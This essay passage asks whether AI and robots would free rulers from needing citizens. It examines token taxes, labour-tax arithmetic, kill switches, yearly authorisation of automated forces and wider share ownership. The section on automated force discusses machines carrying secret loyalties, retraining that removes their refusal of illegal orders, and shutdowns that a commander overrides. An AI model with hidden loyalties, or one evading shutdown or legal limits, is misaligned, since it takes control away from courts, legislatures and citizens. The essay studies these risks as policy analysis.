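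Some readers of *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* think rulers will always need public acceptance. One argues that a government may have to occupy its own country if it attacks protesters, and that robots are no better than soldiers at persuading people to accept a government. Another replies that a ruler with robots needs only the mines and factories used to make more of them. The first answers that no practical number of robots could guard those against a truly hostile population, unless the ruler was willing to kill or drive out the people living there.

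They mostly disagree about how ruthless a ruler would be. The argument also depends on the population still being able to do serious damage, but surveillance might let a government find saboteurs before they acted.

Davidson is hopeful in a different way. He thinks AI could tell governments what citizens want, tell citizens what their governments are doing, and help democratic institutions respond faster to crises. These changes would make votes more useful as long as rulers had to respect them, but would not force rulers to do so.

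### How far rulers still need people in 2026

Governments still need most of their people, and a state that could do without workers is a long way off. In August 2026 the economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that AI had not displaced workers on a wide scale in the United States, though employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers.

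Taxes on work are still governments' largest source of revenue, according to Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*. They use a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood to show how this could change. The most that taxes on work can raise, as a share of national income, is

(1 − *α*) ÷ (1 + *ε* × (1 − *α*)),

where *α* is the share of income that goes to owners of capital and *ε* measures how much taxable work shrinks when taxes rise. In the United States workers have received about 60 per cent of income for over a century, as Kulveit and colleagues note. If *ε* is 0.5 (an invented figure), the most the state could raise from work is 46 per cent of national income. If the workers' share fell to 10 per cent, it would be under 10 per cent, and the government would have to find most of its money elsewhere.

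Armies and police forces still consist mainly of people. Automated weapons are already in use, but von Knebel thinks drones are unlikely to replace soldiers entirely anytime soon. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman* treats the war in Ukraine as a preview of how riflemen fare against drones. One reader of the post argues that frontline drone fighting takes skilled, motivated young people, so a government may need fewer soldiers but depend more on each of them. Software helps the police find suspects, but human officers still make the arrests.

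This could change quickly. Davidson told Gultasli there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that, within five years, AI systems would improve one another so fast that their capabilities would leap ahead. That is one researcher's guess, and robots, factories and armies would presumably take longer to change than software.

### Taxes on AI use

Several proposals aim to protect citizens before then. Irwin and colleagues want researchers to study a "token tax", a percentage surcharge on what AI companies bill customers for tokens, which are small units of text. The firms that rent out computing power would check the token counts. If they couldn't, the AI company would pay a standard rate for that type of model, and as a last resort auditors would inspect the model's workings. The tax would go to the country where the customer used the AI, so countries without AI companies would also benefit.

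A token tax could keep a government solvent, but it would not make the government need its citizens, because the money would come through a small number of companies, much as oil revenue does. Irwin and colleagues urge governments to pass the tax before they lose their reason to look after people. But passing it early does not solve the commitment problem, because a later government could keep collecting the tax and stop spending it on the public.

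Taxes on AI might also preserve people's leverage by making employers slower to replace them. The token tax would do little to slow employers, because Irwin and colleagues would exempt AI services that businesses buy for their own use, to avoid discouraging investment. A firm that replaced its clerks with AI would therefore pay no token tax. Even without the exemption, if AI could do a $100 job for $5, a 10 per cent tax would raise the price only to $5.50.

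Victorian taxation gave voters leverage partly because the Commons could refuse to give the government money. A legislature could keep that power over a token tax by requiring its approval each year before the revenue is spent, but only if the treasury and the banks would refuse to release money without that approval.

### Limits on who commands automated force

Davidson thinks AI systems that replace officials must not obey every instruction. Machines that refused illegal orders would restrain rulers as soldiers and officials do now. This seems the most valuable of the proposals, because a ruler who could not use force illegally would find it much harder to cancel an election, keep the tax money or seize property.

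The machines' refusal is also hard to guarantee, because whoever can retrain them can remove it. A guarantee would require inspectors who can detect secret loyalties in the machines and whom the ruler cannot dismiss. Davidson wants AI companies to disclose much more about how they train and test their systems, which would at least give inspectors some information to start from.

A legislature could also adapt the British Parliament's yearly vote on the army by requiring automated forces to shut down unless it renewed their authorisation. This would be a stronger check than the Victorian rule if the machines did shut down, but useless if their commander could override the shutdown.

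Davidson has also suggested that America's allies should have "kill switches" for its AI data centres, so that the United States could not safely cut those allies off from its best systems. The same idea could work within a country, with courts or opposition parties holding the switches. Like strikers, they could then stop something the ruler relies on. But a ruler might seize the switches or secretly build data centres without them, and the holders could use them for blackmail.

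### Wider ownership

Irwin and colleagues also say researchers should compare token taxes with AI sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of the state, and with AI as a public utility. These would keep wealth in public hands but leave people dependent on government payments. Citizens who owned shares directly would have an income that did not depend on each year's budget. Spreading ownership would also reduce what the rich could gain by abolishing elections, as in the last row of the earlier table.

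That row assumes that a ruler who abolishes the vote would not take people's shares. A ruler whose machines could enforce the end of elections could probably confiscate shares too, so wider ownership does more to reduce the motive for a coup than to prevent one.

People could also own shares without controlling what the machines do. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could stay rich through their investments while AI systems made more and more of the economy's decisions. Shareholders would have more leverage if they could dismiss the people who run the AI companies. But if a chief executive refused to go, they would still need a court to order the removal and someone to carry out the order.
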